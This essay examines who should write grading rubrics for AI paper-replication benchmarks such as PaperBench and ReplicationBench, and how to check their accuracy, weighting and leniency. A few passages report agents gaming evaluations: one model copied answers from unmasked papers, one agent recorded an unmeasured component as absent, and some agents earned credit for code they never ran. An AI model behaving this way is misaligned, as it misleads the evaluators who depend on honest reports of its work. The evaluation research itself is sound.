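# Who should write the grading rubrics for AI paper-replication benchmarks, and how to validate them

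## What a replication rubric is and how it produces a score

A paper-replication benchmark tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published research paper. The agent reads the paper, writes code for its experiments and runs them. Graders then score how much of the paper the agent has replicated using a rubric, which is a list of requirements specific to that paper, each weighted by importance. Errors in the rubric make the score less accurate. Work that skips a key experiment can still get full marks if the rubric omits that experiment, and sound work loses marks if the rubric contains a mistaken requirement.

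*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, set the pattern for paper-replication benchmarks. It uses twenty papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all of which the conference selected for talks or special notice. Replicating any one of them takes a human expert at least several days.

### What the agent hands in

The agent receives the paper and an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code, and it does not see the rubric. Its submission is a code repository with a script called reproduce.sh, which should regenerate the paper's results. The graders copy the repository to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script there, so they can tell whether the code produced the results or the agent typed them into a file.

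Most coding benchmarks grade with unit tests, small programs that call a piece of code and compare its output with a known answer. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, a later replication benchmark, point out that a research paper does not come with known answers. The only specification is the text, with the algorithm in one section and the settings in an appendix table. Each agent also organizes its repository differently, so someone writing a test in advance would not know which function to call. Unit tests do work for single functions drawn from research papers, and two benchmarks that Hu and colleagues cite, LMR-Bench and SciReplicate-Bench, use them this way.

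The other obvious method is to compare the final numbers with the paper's, but an honest replication can miss the published figure because of a different random seed, software version, data-processing choice or compute budget. A matching figure also proves little, since the agent has read the paper and knows what the figure should be. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026), which extends the task to fields such as antenna design and computational chemistry, points out that a simulation can run without errors, give plausible numbers and still represent the wrong physical system. Comparing only the final numbers also gives no partial credit, so an agent that implemented every method correctly but ran out of time would get the same zero as an agent that did nothing.

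### The tree and its three kinds of leaf

PaperBench breaks each paper down into a tree of requirements. The root is a statement such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced". The next level lists the separate contributions, and the levels below that list increasingly narrow outcomes. The writers stopped dividing a requirement once they judged that an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. The requirements at the bottom of the tree are called criteria, or leaves, and a judge (a person or a language model) marks each one pass or fail. The twenty rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. One leaf, from a reinforcement-learning paper, requires that the code sort a reward signal into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

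Every leaf has one of three types, and the type determines which files the judge reads. The examples below come from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after further training.

- A code-development leaf is about whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation. Example: code exists that generates a named model's predictions on a named test set and grades them by exact match. The judge reads the source code and does not look at any output.
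- An execution leaf is about whether something happened when reproduce.sh ran. Example: the script ran the evaluation of one forecasting method, with a component called the frequency prior removed, on every configuration in a table of the paper, and recorded the accuracy scores. The judge reads the code and the log of the run.
- A result-match leaf is about whether the outcome agrees with the paper. Example: the recorded scores show that removing the frequency prior lowers average accuracy in every setup. The judge reads the log and the output files, and no longer the source code.

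The result-match example specifies the direction of a result without giving a number. This fits the agent's instructions, where it is told that graders will look for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error.

Starace and colleagues use all three types of leaf, with the code-development and execution leaves giving credit for progress towards a result. In principle, result-match leaves alone would be enough, since a submission that matches all the results has replicated the paper by definition, but nearly every submission would then score close to zero. Code-development leaves alone would also be enough if a reader could tell from the source whether code is correct, but in practice nobody can without running it.

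The twenty papers' rubrics together contain 3,674 code-development leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and only 566 result-match leaves, about 7% of the total. Rubric sizes also vary widely, from 69 leaves to 1,963. PaperBench's headline figure is the average of the twenty papers' scores, so the largest rubric counts for one twentieth of it despite holding almost a quarter of all leaves. On average, a flawed leaf also distorts the score far more in the smallest rubric than in the largest.

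### From leaves to a score

Each node in the tree has a weight, which expresses its importance relative to its siblings (the other nodes under the same parent). Weight is meant to track importance to the paper and not how hard the thing is to do. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed leaf 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

score(parent) = Σ weight(child) × score(child) ÷ Σ weight(child)

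The judge's marks pass up the tree by this rule, and the figure at the root is the replication score.

A node's normalised weight is its weight divided by the total weight of its sibling group, itself included. The root's score is the sum of its children's scores, each multiplied by its normalised weight, and each child's score is calculated the same way from its own children. A leaf's share of the total score is therefore the product of the normalised weights on the path from the root down to it, and the shares of all leaves add up to one. *PaperBenchX* states its scoring rule directly in that form, as a sum of leaf scores times "effective" weights.

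A branch's share of the score is fixed higher up in the tree, regardless of how many leaves the branch has. Adding a leaf only reduces the weight of the other leaves in that branch.

For example, a small rubric might have a root with three children. "Methods" has weight 3 and two leaves of weight 1 each. "Runs" has weight 1 and a single leaf. "Results" has weight 2, with a leaf of weight 1 for the main result and a leaf of weight 3 for an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method to see whether it matters. The ablation leaf's share of the total score is 2/6 × 3/4, or 25%.

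Suppose a submission does everything except the ablation. The table shows each leaf's share of the total and the submission's score under the correct rubric and two faulty versions. In one, the writer forgot the ablation. In the other, the writer included the ablation but added a third methods leaf, of weight 1, for a detail that isn't in the paper, and the submission fails that leaf.

| Leaf | Sound rubric | Ablation forgotten | Unfounded leaf added |
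|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (passed) | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Method B (passed) | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Unfounded detail (failed) | – | – | 16.7% |
| Run (passed) | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Main result (passed) | 8.3% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Ablation (failed) | 25% | – | 25% |
| **Replication score** | **75%** | **100%** | **58.3%** |

The same code scores 75%, 100% or 58.3% under the three versions, although the judge marked every leaf correctly each time. In the second version, the missing leaf's weight went to the main result, which now counts for four times as much as it should.

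If the writer makes both mistakes, the score is 83.3%, which is closer to the correct 75% than the score with either mistake alone. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, so a plausible total is weak evidence that a rubric is right.

### Rubric error, judge error and accuracy

A rubric error is a missing, wrong, vague or badly weighted criterion, which distorts the score even when the judge applies it correctly. A judge error is a wrong pass or fail decision on a criterion that is itself sound. Suppose that the judge, working from the sound rubric, overlooks the missing ablation and passes that leaf. The score is again 100%, exactly as if the writer had forgotten it. A more careful judge would bring the score back down to 75%, but no judge, however careful, can mark a leaf that does not exist. (PaperBench's own automated judge does make mistakes on individual leaves, which is a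 separate problem.)

An accurate rubric is complete, correct, checkable, fairly weighted and open to valid alternative implementations. Some of these properties are much easier to define than others.

Completeness has a fairly exact meaning in a tree, which is that satisfying all of a node's children satisfies the node itself. Starace and colleagues build their rubrics this way, and only this justifies grading just the leaves. In the example, leaving the ablation leaf out of "results" breaks the condition, because a submission can pass every child while part of the parent remains undone. Completeness also depends on the scope someone sets. PaperBench excludes experiments that appear only in a paper's appendix, so a rubric with no leaf for them is still complete.

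Correctness means that each criterion describes something the paper's experiments involve. The unfounded methods leaf does not meet this standard, and such leaves occur in practice. Hu and colleagues had a language model extract candidate implementation requirements from thirty papers, and human reviewers rejected about 17% of these requirements. Some of the rejected or changed requirements described an earlier method that the paper only cited.

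A criterion is checkable if a competent judge can decide from the submitted files whether it is met. The leaf about 32 bins is easy to check because the judge only has to find one short calculation. "The training setup is sensible" would not be checkable, because two careful judges could disagree about it without either being mistaken. A criterion can be easy to check and still be lenient, meaning that a submission can pass it without replicating what the criterion is meant to test. For example, a leaf would be lenient if it only required a file of ablation scores to exist, whatever the file contained.

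The more exactly a criterion describes one implementation, the easier it is to mark, but the more likely it is to fail a submission that reached the same result by another legitimate method. If a paper sorts rewards into 32 bins, code that sorts them into the same bins with a lookup table should clearly pass. Whether code with 64 bins should pass depends on whether the number of bins matters to the paper's findings, so the person writing the leaf has to know whether it does. *PaperBenchX* requires the experts who build its tasks to set out the valid methodological alternatives at the start, when they define a task's scope.

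Fair weighting is the hardest of the five to define, because importance is a matter of judgement. Starace and colleagues concede that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". Two accurate rubrics for one paper can therefore give the same submission somewhat different scores, so accuracy cannot mean agreement with a single true rubric. Dropping the weights does not avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues take a plain average over all requirements, so a method split into ten requirements counts ten times as much as a method written as one.

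PaperBench's first results show how much weighting can matter. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall, with 35.4% on code-development leaves, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on result match. If the three types had equal weight, the same submissions would have scored roughly 13% (a simple average of the three figures).

### Why rubric errors matter more as scores rise

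When the best agents scored around 20%, a few faulty leaves mattered little, because most of the missing marks were plainly the agents' own doing. That may no longer be true, at least on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test in which the judge marks only the code-development leaves and nobody runs the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it in 2025. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published Code-Dev scores of 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max and 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs used a different judge model from OpenAI's, so the comparison with 2025 is loose, and The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) cautions that the figures come from internal runs without independent verification. If an agent really is at 93, the score alone can't show whether the missing seven points are failures of the agent or leaves that no good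 submission should have to pass, or whether lenient leaves supplied some of the 93.

Rubric errors matter more when a benchmark sets a pass threshold. *PaperBenchX* counts a task as fully reproduced only when the score is above 90%. The best of ten agent configurations fully reproduced 14% of the tasks, although average scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%. The median task has 38 criteria. If four criteria of average weight on such a task wrongly failed sound work, a perfect replication could score at most just under 90%, so no agent could fully reproduce the task.

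### Who could write it

A benchmark's builders can write the rubric with one of the paper's authors, as OpenAI did for PaperBench, or have independent experts in the field write it, as UniPat AI did. They can also have a language model write it, which is called a generated rubric. The main attraction of a generated rubric is that it takes less expert effort. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* that the expert effort each paper needs limits how far benchmarks like PaperBench can grow.

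An author knows what was done in the experiments, an outside expert has no stake in the outcome, and a model can produce a rubric for every paper at a conference, but none of these advantages guarantees an accurate rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics in the evaluation and training of language models, treats rubric quality as something people must actively secure. This is difficult for replication because there is no answer key to check a rubric against. If an author's rubric has no leaf for the ablation and an expert's gives it a quarter of the marks, either at least one rubric is wrong or the author and the expert disagree about what matters, and comparing the two rubrics does not show which.

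## Rubrics written with the paper's authors

OpenAI's engineers wrote the first drafts of PaperBench's rubrics, and one author from each of the twenty papers checked the draft for that paper and gave advice. OpenAI describes the rubrics as "co-developed" with the authors, which may suggest a larger role than they had.

### How OpenAI wrote the rubrics

Starace and colleagues describe a procedure that took several weeks for each paper:

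1. Two research engineers read the paper and draft the rubric.
2. Internal reviewers go through the draft in several rounds, and the engineers revise its structure and content.
3. The author, who works under a formal agreement with OpenAI, checks that the rubric is correct. The engineers ask about anything ambiguous in the paper's methods or results, often over several more rounds.
4. The engineers put the author's clarifications into the addendum.
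5. The author approves the final version.

Checking a rubric takes an author a lot of work. At one minute per leaf, an author would need about seven hours to go through the average rubric, which has 416 leaves, and almost 33 hours for the largest, which has 1,963. Starace and colleagues do not report how long the authors spent. An author reading a finished draft is also more likely to notice a wrong criterion than a missing one, because nothing in the draft shows what was left out.

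### What the author knows

Research papers rarely include every detail needed to repeat their experiments, and people who have only the published article fill the gaps differently. In a large project to repeat Brazilian biomedical experiments, several laboratories took on each experiment and made their own decisions about anything the article left out. This produced three different protocols per experiment, according to *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*.

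Agents would presumably fill gaps differently too, so a rubric that accepted only one way would penalize agents that reasonably chose another. The author can say what the research team did, and the engineers can tell the agent in the addendum. This only works if the rubric and the addendum agree. If the engineers learn a setting from the author and write it into a criterion but leave it out of the addendum, agents are graded on something they could not have known. Some papers also have a second addendum that only the judge sees, with reference information for grading.

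The authors' published code can't fully replace their help. Starace and colleagues found that such code is often incomplete or contains bugs. When the code and the paper disagree, the authors may be the only people who know which version produced the published results.

Authors also help decide which parts of the paper are out of scope, which the addendum lists for the agent. They advised on which results matter for a replication and how much weight each should have. Since other versions of the rubric would be "no less valid", the weights an author approves are a well-informed opinion, and another author of the same paper might have chosen different ones.

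Some replication projects deliberately do without the authors' extra information. *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, the plan for the biomedical project, keeps unpublished details from the replicating laboratories on the grounds that they would make findings look more reproducible than they are from the published information alone. The organizers still ask authors for their protocols, but only to measure afterwards how far the replications departed from them.

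The addendum makes sense in PaperBench because the benchmark tests agents, not the scientific literature, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for something a paper left out. But the score then measures how well an agent can replicate a paper with the author's notes. Most published papers come without such notes, so an agent would probably do worse on them.

### What it costs

Starace and colleagues call the rubrics the most time-consuming part of building PaperBench. A rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of work on average. They also estimate that each rubric takes an expert several full days.

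If a rubric takes fifty hours, it would cost roughly $5,000 per paper, or $100,000 for all twenty, at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume for expert graders. They estimate that a single run of OpenAI's o1 on the twenty papers costs about $8,000, plus $66 per paper for automated grading. The rubrics are a one-off expense that benefits everyone who later uses the benchmark.

So a large AI company, at least, would probably find it harder to find skilled rubric writers than to pay for the work. Starace and colleagues had trouble training others to write rubrics to the standard they wanted, and they expect this to make the process hard for others to repeat. Involving a paper's author doesn't remove this difficulty, since someone still has to write a draft good enough to be worth the author's time.

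### Which papers get in

A benchmark that needs authors' help can include only papers whose authors will collaborate. OpenAI used GPT-4o to filter the ICML papers. One filter removed any paper where at least 75% of the authors had affiliations that made collaboration seem unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial labs or with certain countries. Other filters removed papers that needed several machines to train a model or that depended on closed models such as GPT-4.

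The team then picked at random from the remaining papers, read its picks to check for problems the filters had missed, and wrote to their authors. It approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

The affiliation filter excludes a lot of research done mainly inside companies. Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench in AI companies' safety frameworks, where one concern is how much AI could speed up those companies' own research. A high score on mostly academic papers is less direct evidence of that speedup.

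The 20 authors who agreed may also differ from the 22 who did not. Authors who remember their experiments well and have kept their code in good order have less reason to refuse. If that affected who took part, the papers in PaperBench would be easier to replicate than similar papers by other authors. Starace and colleagues do not compare the two groups, so it's hard to say whether this happened.

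### ReplicationBench: authors as task writers

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), an astrophysics benchmark, had authors do more of the writing. It divides twenty papers into 111 tasks. The papers' own authors wrote most of the tasks and also supplied source code and intermediate data. The benchmark team put out a call in several astrophysics communities, approached some further authors to add variety, and accepted only papers with an author who was willing to collaborate closely.

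The papers recruited this way come largely from one professional network. At least 17 of the 20 share an author with ReplicationBench, and 12 of the benchmark's 13 authors are at Stanford. The team may have started from its own papers or offered co-authorship to contributors.

ReplicationBench grades each task on one or more numbers instead of a rubric, which Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid because of the work involved. In an easy task, the agent counts the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. In one of the hardest, it builds a method for calculating gravitational forces and reports the median error. The author sets a tolerance around each answer to allow for legitimate differences between implementations, and the agent gets credit for a task only if all its values are within tolerance.

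Setting the tolerance takes the same kind of judgement as writing a rubric criterion, because sound work fails if the tolerance is too narrow and an agent can pass with the wrong method if it is too wide. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22% on average.

Ye and colleagues checked the tasks and the agents' answers in several ways:

- They used a language model to remove the answers from the text of each paper, then prompted a model to search for any that were left. When they gave agents the unmasked papers instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, with agents copying values instead of computing them. Several other models' scores hardly changed.
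- They asked models to guess the answers without running any code. The models guessed correctly less than 9% of the time.
- Ten of the papers' authors each read attempts by three models at one of their own papers. They rated how well the agent had understood the task, how well it had carried it out and whether it had cheated.

The authors' comments show what a specialist can see in a submission. One paper, on gas flowing out of galaxies, splits the gas's light into two components. One agent did this correctly in the first task, but in the next it fitted only one component and recorded the other as absent, as if it had looked for it and found nothing. Ye and colleagues note that such mistakes are not necessarily obvious to non-experts.

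Another author reviewed an agent's attempt to replicate a paper on calibrating a radio telescope. The agent had used the wrong formula and missed the published values, but the author thought it had captured the "spirit" of the task because its results had roughly the right shape. A rubric could give credit for that, but grading by numbers does not. The author also pointed out that the paper explained the formula but the task instructions did not. Reading an attempt had prompted the author to re-examine the task's wording, so authors may be more useful as reviewers once there are submissions to read.

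Most of these checks concern leaked answers and the agents' behaviour, so they provide less evidence on whether the authors chose the right tasks. Each paper has between two and ten tasks, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that contributors varied in how they divided up their papers and rated difficulty, despite detailed guidance. For another eleven papers, the team had a language model draft the tasks and experts in the field review them, which takes much less human work.

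### Does advice from the original authors help?

Neither benchmark compared author-checked criteria with criteria that no author had seen. The closest experiments come from psychology, where researchers have tested whether advice from original authors makes replications more likely to succeed.

Such experiments are rare. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, lists 69 measures that might help, but 52 of them were not tested in any of the studies it covers.

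When a replication fails, the original authors may object that the replicators misunderstood the method. The Many Labs projects, in which many laboratories repeat the same study, tested this objection twice. Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* repeated a 1994 experiment in which people who had been thinking about their own death defended their worldview more strongly. It compared a protocol that drew on the original authors' advice with protocols that replicators with little expertise in the area designed themselves. The organizers recruited 21 laboratories and barred a random half from seeking expert advice.

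The effect did not appear with or without the authors' help. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) analysed 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants after exclusions, and estimated the overall effect at 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Other researchers had reanalysed the data in 2020, using a preprint of the study. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* reports that they varied which laboratories and participants to include, and that most versions gave evidence against the effect. Klein and colleagues call their result "non-diagnostic" on the value of author involvement, since no advice could help laboratories find an effect that does not exist.

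In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues revisited ten studies from an earlier replication project. In each case, the original authors had raised concerns about the replication's design before anyone collected data. Only one of the ten replications had found a statistically significant effect. The Many Labs 5 teams revised the protocols, put them through formal peer review, and ran the old and new versions side by side in three to nine laboratories per study, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study.

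The table gives the median effect size at each stage as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the strongest possible.

| Version of the study | Median effect size (r) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| Earlier replications | 0.11 |
| Earlier protocols, run again | 0.04 |
| Revised protocols | 0.05 |

Acting on expert advice changed the results very little. The average difference between the old and revised protocols was 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. The original authors' concerns were on record before the first replications failed, so they were not excuses after the fact.

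This is stronger evidence than Many Labs 4 provides, although it has a similar weakness. When Ebersole and colleagues combined the original studies with all the replications, the ten effects ranged from 0 to 0.15. With effects this small, even an excellent protocol would have found little. The experiment makes it unlikely that better advice would have made these ten findings replicate, but expert advice might still matter a lot when an effect is real but hard to produce.

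The results apply only partly to rubrics, because both projects tested protocols rather than grading criteria. Advice on a protocol is meant to help the replicator get the result, while advice on a rubric is meant to help the grader recognize whether the replicator got it. Rubric advice can do this even if it doesn't make any replication more successful. For example, an author who tells the engineers that a criterion describes the wrong dataset makes the rubric more accurate, and the Many Labs results don't contradict that.

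Many Labs 5 is more relevant to claims about which details matter. The original authors expected certain departures from their methods to be important, but correcting them changed very little. A machine-learning author who insists a setting is essential could be wrong in the same way, and a criterion based on that advice would fail sound submissions that used a different value. Authors are the best available source on what they did, but whether the result depends on it needs to be tested. In machine learning, the engineers can often do this by changing the setting and rerunning the code.

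PaperBench's procedure could also be used to test author review directly, because the engineers finish a draft rubric before the author sees it. Grading the same submissions with the draft and the final rubric would show how much the author's corrections change the scores. Starace and colleagues do not report such a comparison, or how many criteria the authors changed.

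## What rubric writers overlook and where criteria become lenient

Authors know their papers best, but that knowledge can cause errors in a rubric. An author may leave out steps that seem obvious, treat details of the original code as essential, or reject other valid ways of getting the same result. Authors may also want their papers to replicate. Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them, so it isn't clear whether an author's involvement makes a rubric too lenient or too strict overall.

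### Steps too familiar to mention

People who know something well find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *Political polarization*, a paper that applies the idea to politics, attributes the bias partly to people assuming that others know a fact because it comes easily to their own minds. Tullis and Feder (2023), who ran four experiments on the bias, think it may explain why teachers systematically overestimate what their students know. They also cite evidence that warning people about the bias does not reduce it.

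Experts can also overlook routine steps. Surgeons teaching an operation often leave out steps they have practised until they no longer think about them. A machine-learning researcher who always rescales the data before training might forget to mention rescaling in the paper, and then not notice that the rubric has no leaf for it.

A forgotten leaf raises the score of a submission that skips the step, as in the earlier example of the missing ablation, but lowers the score of an imperfect submission that includes it. Suppose a submission would pass six of the ten equally weighted leaves a rubric should have, for a score of 60%. If the rubric writer forgets one of those six, the score falls to five out of nine, or 56%. Agents are likely to miss a step that the paper doesn't mention, so forgetting the leaf for such a step probably raises scores more often than it lowers them.

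The same oversight can also lower scores. If reproducing the published result requires rescaling the data, but neither the paper nor the addendum mentions this, agents will fail the leaf for that result however closely they follow the paper.

PaperBench's engineers, who had not run the experiments, could catch some of these omissions by questioning the authors. But readers can only ask about gaps they notice, and some gaps show up only when someone tries to write the code. The psychological research gives us reason to expect such omissions, but it concerns teaching and guessing what other people know, so we can't use it to estimate how common the omissions are in rubrics.

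### The author's own way of doing it

An author remembers how the original code worked but may not remember which parts were deliberate. The team might have chosen a batch size because a larger one did not fit in memory, or used a library's default settings without looking at them. A rubric leaf that requires such a detail lowers the scores of submissions that use another reasonable setting.

Bugs in the original code, which Starace and colleagues found to be common, can have the same effect. If a published figure depends on a bug, an agent that implements the method correctly will get a different figure and fail the leaf.

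An author may also recognize only one of several routes to a result. Suppose a paper estimates a quantity by simulation, and an agent derives a formula that gives it exactly. The agent would fail a leaf that requires "code that runs the simulation 10,000 times", even though it would pass one that requires a sufficiently accurate estimate. This error also lowers scores, probably most for the most capable agents, since they are more likely to find a route the author did not consider.

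The ReplicationBench author who forgave a wrong formula was less rigid, but that author was reading a finished attempt. It is probably easier to recognize a reasonable alternative than to think of it in advance.

### The author's stake in the result

A successful replication makes a paper look more reliable, so its author has an interest in a rubric that produces high scores. The author could raise scores without writing any false leaf criteria, by recommending that a doubtful result be left out of scope or by giving more weight to the results that are easiest to reproduce. This would be hard to detect, because every rubric writer has to make decisions about scope and weight, and most of those decisions are defensible.

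Authors may have a fairly weak interest in their papers scoring high on a benchmark for AI agents, because people mostly attribute a low score to the agent. But Starace and colleagues publish each agent's scores paper by paper. In one set of runs, o1's average ranged from about 10% on one paper to 47% on another, and a reader could treat these figures as a ranking of how well the papers replicate. Some authors might even prefer a low score because it would suggest that their work is difficult.

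An author who is confident in the paper can also write too strict a rubric, because they have little reason to allow for an error in the published result. If that result is wrong, a careful replication fails the result-match leaf, while one that repeats the original mistake may pass.

### Criteria change when people see submissions

Some omissions don't depend on who writes the rubric. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people often don't know their criteria until they have graded some work.

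They watched nine practitioners, all experienced in building products on language models, set up an automatic evaluation of a model's output on 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe them. A language model suggested criteria, which the participants could edit before grading outputs as good or bad.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this only of most items. Shankar and colleagues call these changes "criteria drift".

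Seeing outputs also revealed that participants meant different things by the same words. All of them had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore hashtags entirely, so "#Nike" should produce no entry. Another accepted an entry for Nike as long as the model dropped the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, code that looked for the "#" character, which matched only what the second participant wanted. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," a third participant said about a similar case.

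This was a small study of a short task, and the participants were deciding what they themselves wanted. The writer of a replication rubric has the paper as an outside standard, so criteria about what the original researchers did should change less. Criteria seem more likely to change when they can't be checked against the paper, such as those about which alternative methods to accept and which shortcuts to rule out. No one can list all the shortcuts in advance, and any that the writer did not foresee will raise scores.

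A writer who finishes a rubric before seeing any submissions will probably miss some criteria, even if they wrote the paper themselves. Starace and colleagues do not describe anyone grading trial submissions before a paper's author approves its PaperBench rubric.

Revising a rubric after seeing submissions can make it too lenient. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. A benchmark has to avoid lowering its standard this way, because a rubric that adapts to the agents it grades can't show whether they are improving. One compromise is to revise the rubric on trial submissions and then freeze it before grading the agents being compared. It may still need changes later, since Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle while new outputs keep coming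 in.

### How a rubric becomes lenient

A rubric whose leaves are all correct is still lenient if a submission can get much of the credit without reproducing the paper's results.

The most direct cause of leniency is leaving out the hard results. The writer may have a good reason, such as an experiment needing more computing power than agents will have. But the rubric then covers an easier version of the paper, and readers can't tell this from the score.

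A rubric can also become lenient by putting little weight on results. The share of leaves that concern results varies widely across PaperBench's rubrics. In the rubric for a paper on transfer learning in image generators, 71 of 172 leaves are result-match leaves, compared with only 21 of 921 in the rubric for the paper on what language models forget, where 872 are code-development leaves. These counts don't prove that the second rubric is more lenient, because a branch's share of the score depends on its weight. Anyone reviewing a rubric should therefore calculate how much of the total score depends on results.

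The third cause is credit for code that nobody has run. PaperBench Code-Dev gives only this kind of credit, so comparing it with the full benchmark indicates how much such credit can raise scores. In 2025, Starace and colleagues tested o1 on both versions with the same scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), which prevented o1 from ending its work early. The model scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

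The difference comes from which leaves are graded, not from better work on Code-Dev, since o1 scored almost the same on the code-development leaves of the full benchmark. The table compares o1's scores on the full benchmark with the best human attempts at three of the papers, by people who have or are working towards a PhD in machine learning. All figures are percentages.

| | Code development | Execution | Result match | Full rubric |
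|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, all twenty papers | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

On average, o1 scored 24.4% on PaperBench while matching none of the results. Nearly all of that credit must have come from code-development leaves, where it scored 43.3%, so those leaves must hold roughly half of the total weight or slightly more. An agent could therefore score about 50% by writing code that looks right to the judge and never running it.

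The agents did something similar. The graders allowed each reproduce.sh script up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes.

Code-Dev scores also poorly predict which attempts would do well on the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions is 0.48, so Code-Dev scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores. Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a "preliminary noisy indication" of performance. The gap may be smaller for newer agents that run and debug their code more reliably. In 2026, Qwen published Code-Dev scores above 90, but without full scores for the same agents, we can't tell how many of the papers' results they could reproduce.

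Even the best human attempts earned only 8.9% on PaperBench's result-match leaves. Matching published results may be very difficult in the time available, or some of these leaves may be too strict. If some are too strict, PaperBench could be grading results too harshly and code too leniently.

A rubric's structure can also add to the leniency. PaperBench's rubrics list requirements roughly in order of dependency, but they don't specify which earlier leaves a later leaf needs. The judge grades each leaf separately, so a submission might implement a method incorrectly, run it on every dataset and still pass the execution leaves because the runs took place. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could record these dependencies explicitly. A benchmark could then withhold credit for running an incorrectly implemented method.

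*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) shows a similar gap between rubric credit and final results. Agents earned some rubric credit in 725 of 770 runs (94%), but few runs passed a strict check of the final answer. Among attempts at the same problem, the correlation between rubric score and success was 0.34. Runs with very high rubric scores were more likely to succeed, but small and moderate differences in score meant little. These rubrics grade an agent's whole course of work on an analysis, not the replication of a paper, so the numbers may not carry over to replication benchmarks.

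Some of this leniency is deliberate, because partial credit is meant to measure progress towards a result. But it misleads people who read the total score as the share of a paper that an agent has replicated. Publishing separate scores for code, execution and results, as Starace and colleagues do, largely prevents this.

### Evidence that authors can be strict

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases in which authors harshly graded AI agents' work on their own research questions. This suggests that authors may not be lenient in general.

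They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each one, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 a central research question from the paper, six days, $3,000 of API credit and a GPU budget. The agent had to write its own paper without seeing the original. One or more of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1.

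Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors might have marked the agents down for taking a different approach from their own, but two of the study's findings make this less likely to be the main explanation. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. Automated reviewers, which had no approach of their own, also raised many of the same objections, including the use of small, hand-picked sets of examples.

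The automated reviewers were more lenient than the authors. The agents' built-in reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The automated reviews also listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equal. The authors identified the flaws that made the papers unpublishable. Their ability to do this would be most useful for setting the weights in a rubric.

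This is limited evidence about replication rubrics. It covers two papers, and the reviewers gave an overall judgement instead of grading a list of criteria. They knew that an AI had written the work and were co-authors of the study. Their incentives also differed from those of someone helping to write a rubric. They lost nothing by rejecting an agent's answer to a question they had already answered, whereas a successful replication would have supported their own work. The reviews show that authors can be strict, but not that they would be equally strict when a high score helps their paper.

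Another sign of strictness is that Starace and colleagues, in PaperBench, do not expect the paper authors' own code to get a perfect score, because it has gaps and bugs. If the rubrics were descriptions of that code that the authors had approved, the code should pass every code-development leaf. The expected shortfall suggests that the rubrics follow the papers more closely than the code.

But the authors' code would lose marks even under a lenient rubric. It doesn't include the reproduce.sh script that PaperBench requires, and a submission without one scores zero on every execution and result-match leaf. An imperfect score would therefore need to be broken down by leaf type before it could count as evidence of a strict rubric.

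### What a direct comparison would need

The best test would be to have authors and independent experts write rubrics for the same papers, then grade the same submissions with both. No such comparison has turned up. It is plausible that authors are too lenient, or that they insist on details that don't matter, but nobody is known to have measured either risk.

This comparison needs more than one rubric from each writer. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), one language model wrote three rubrics for each coding task from the same instructions. The rubrics were similar in average length and in how they divided the weight between broad categories. A judge graded 400 pieces of code five times with each rubric. Scores for the same piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric.

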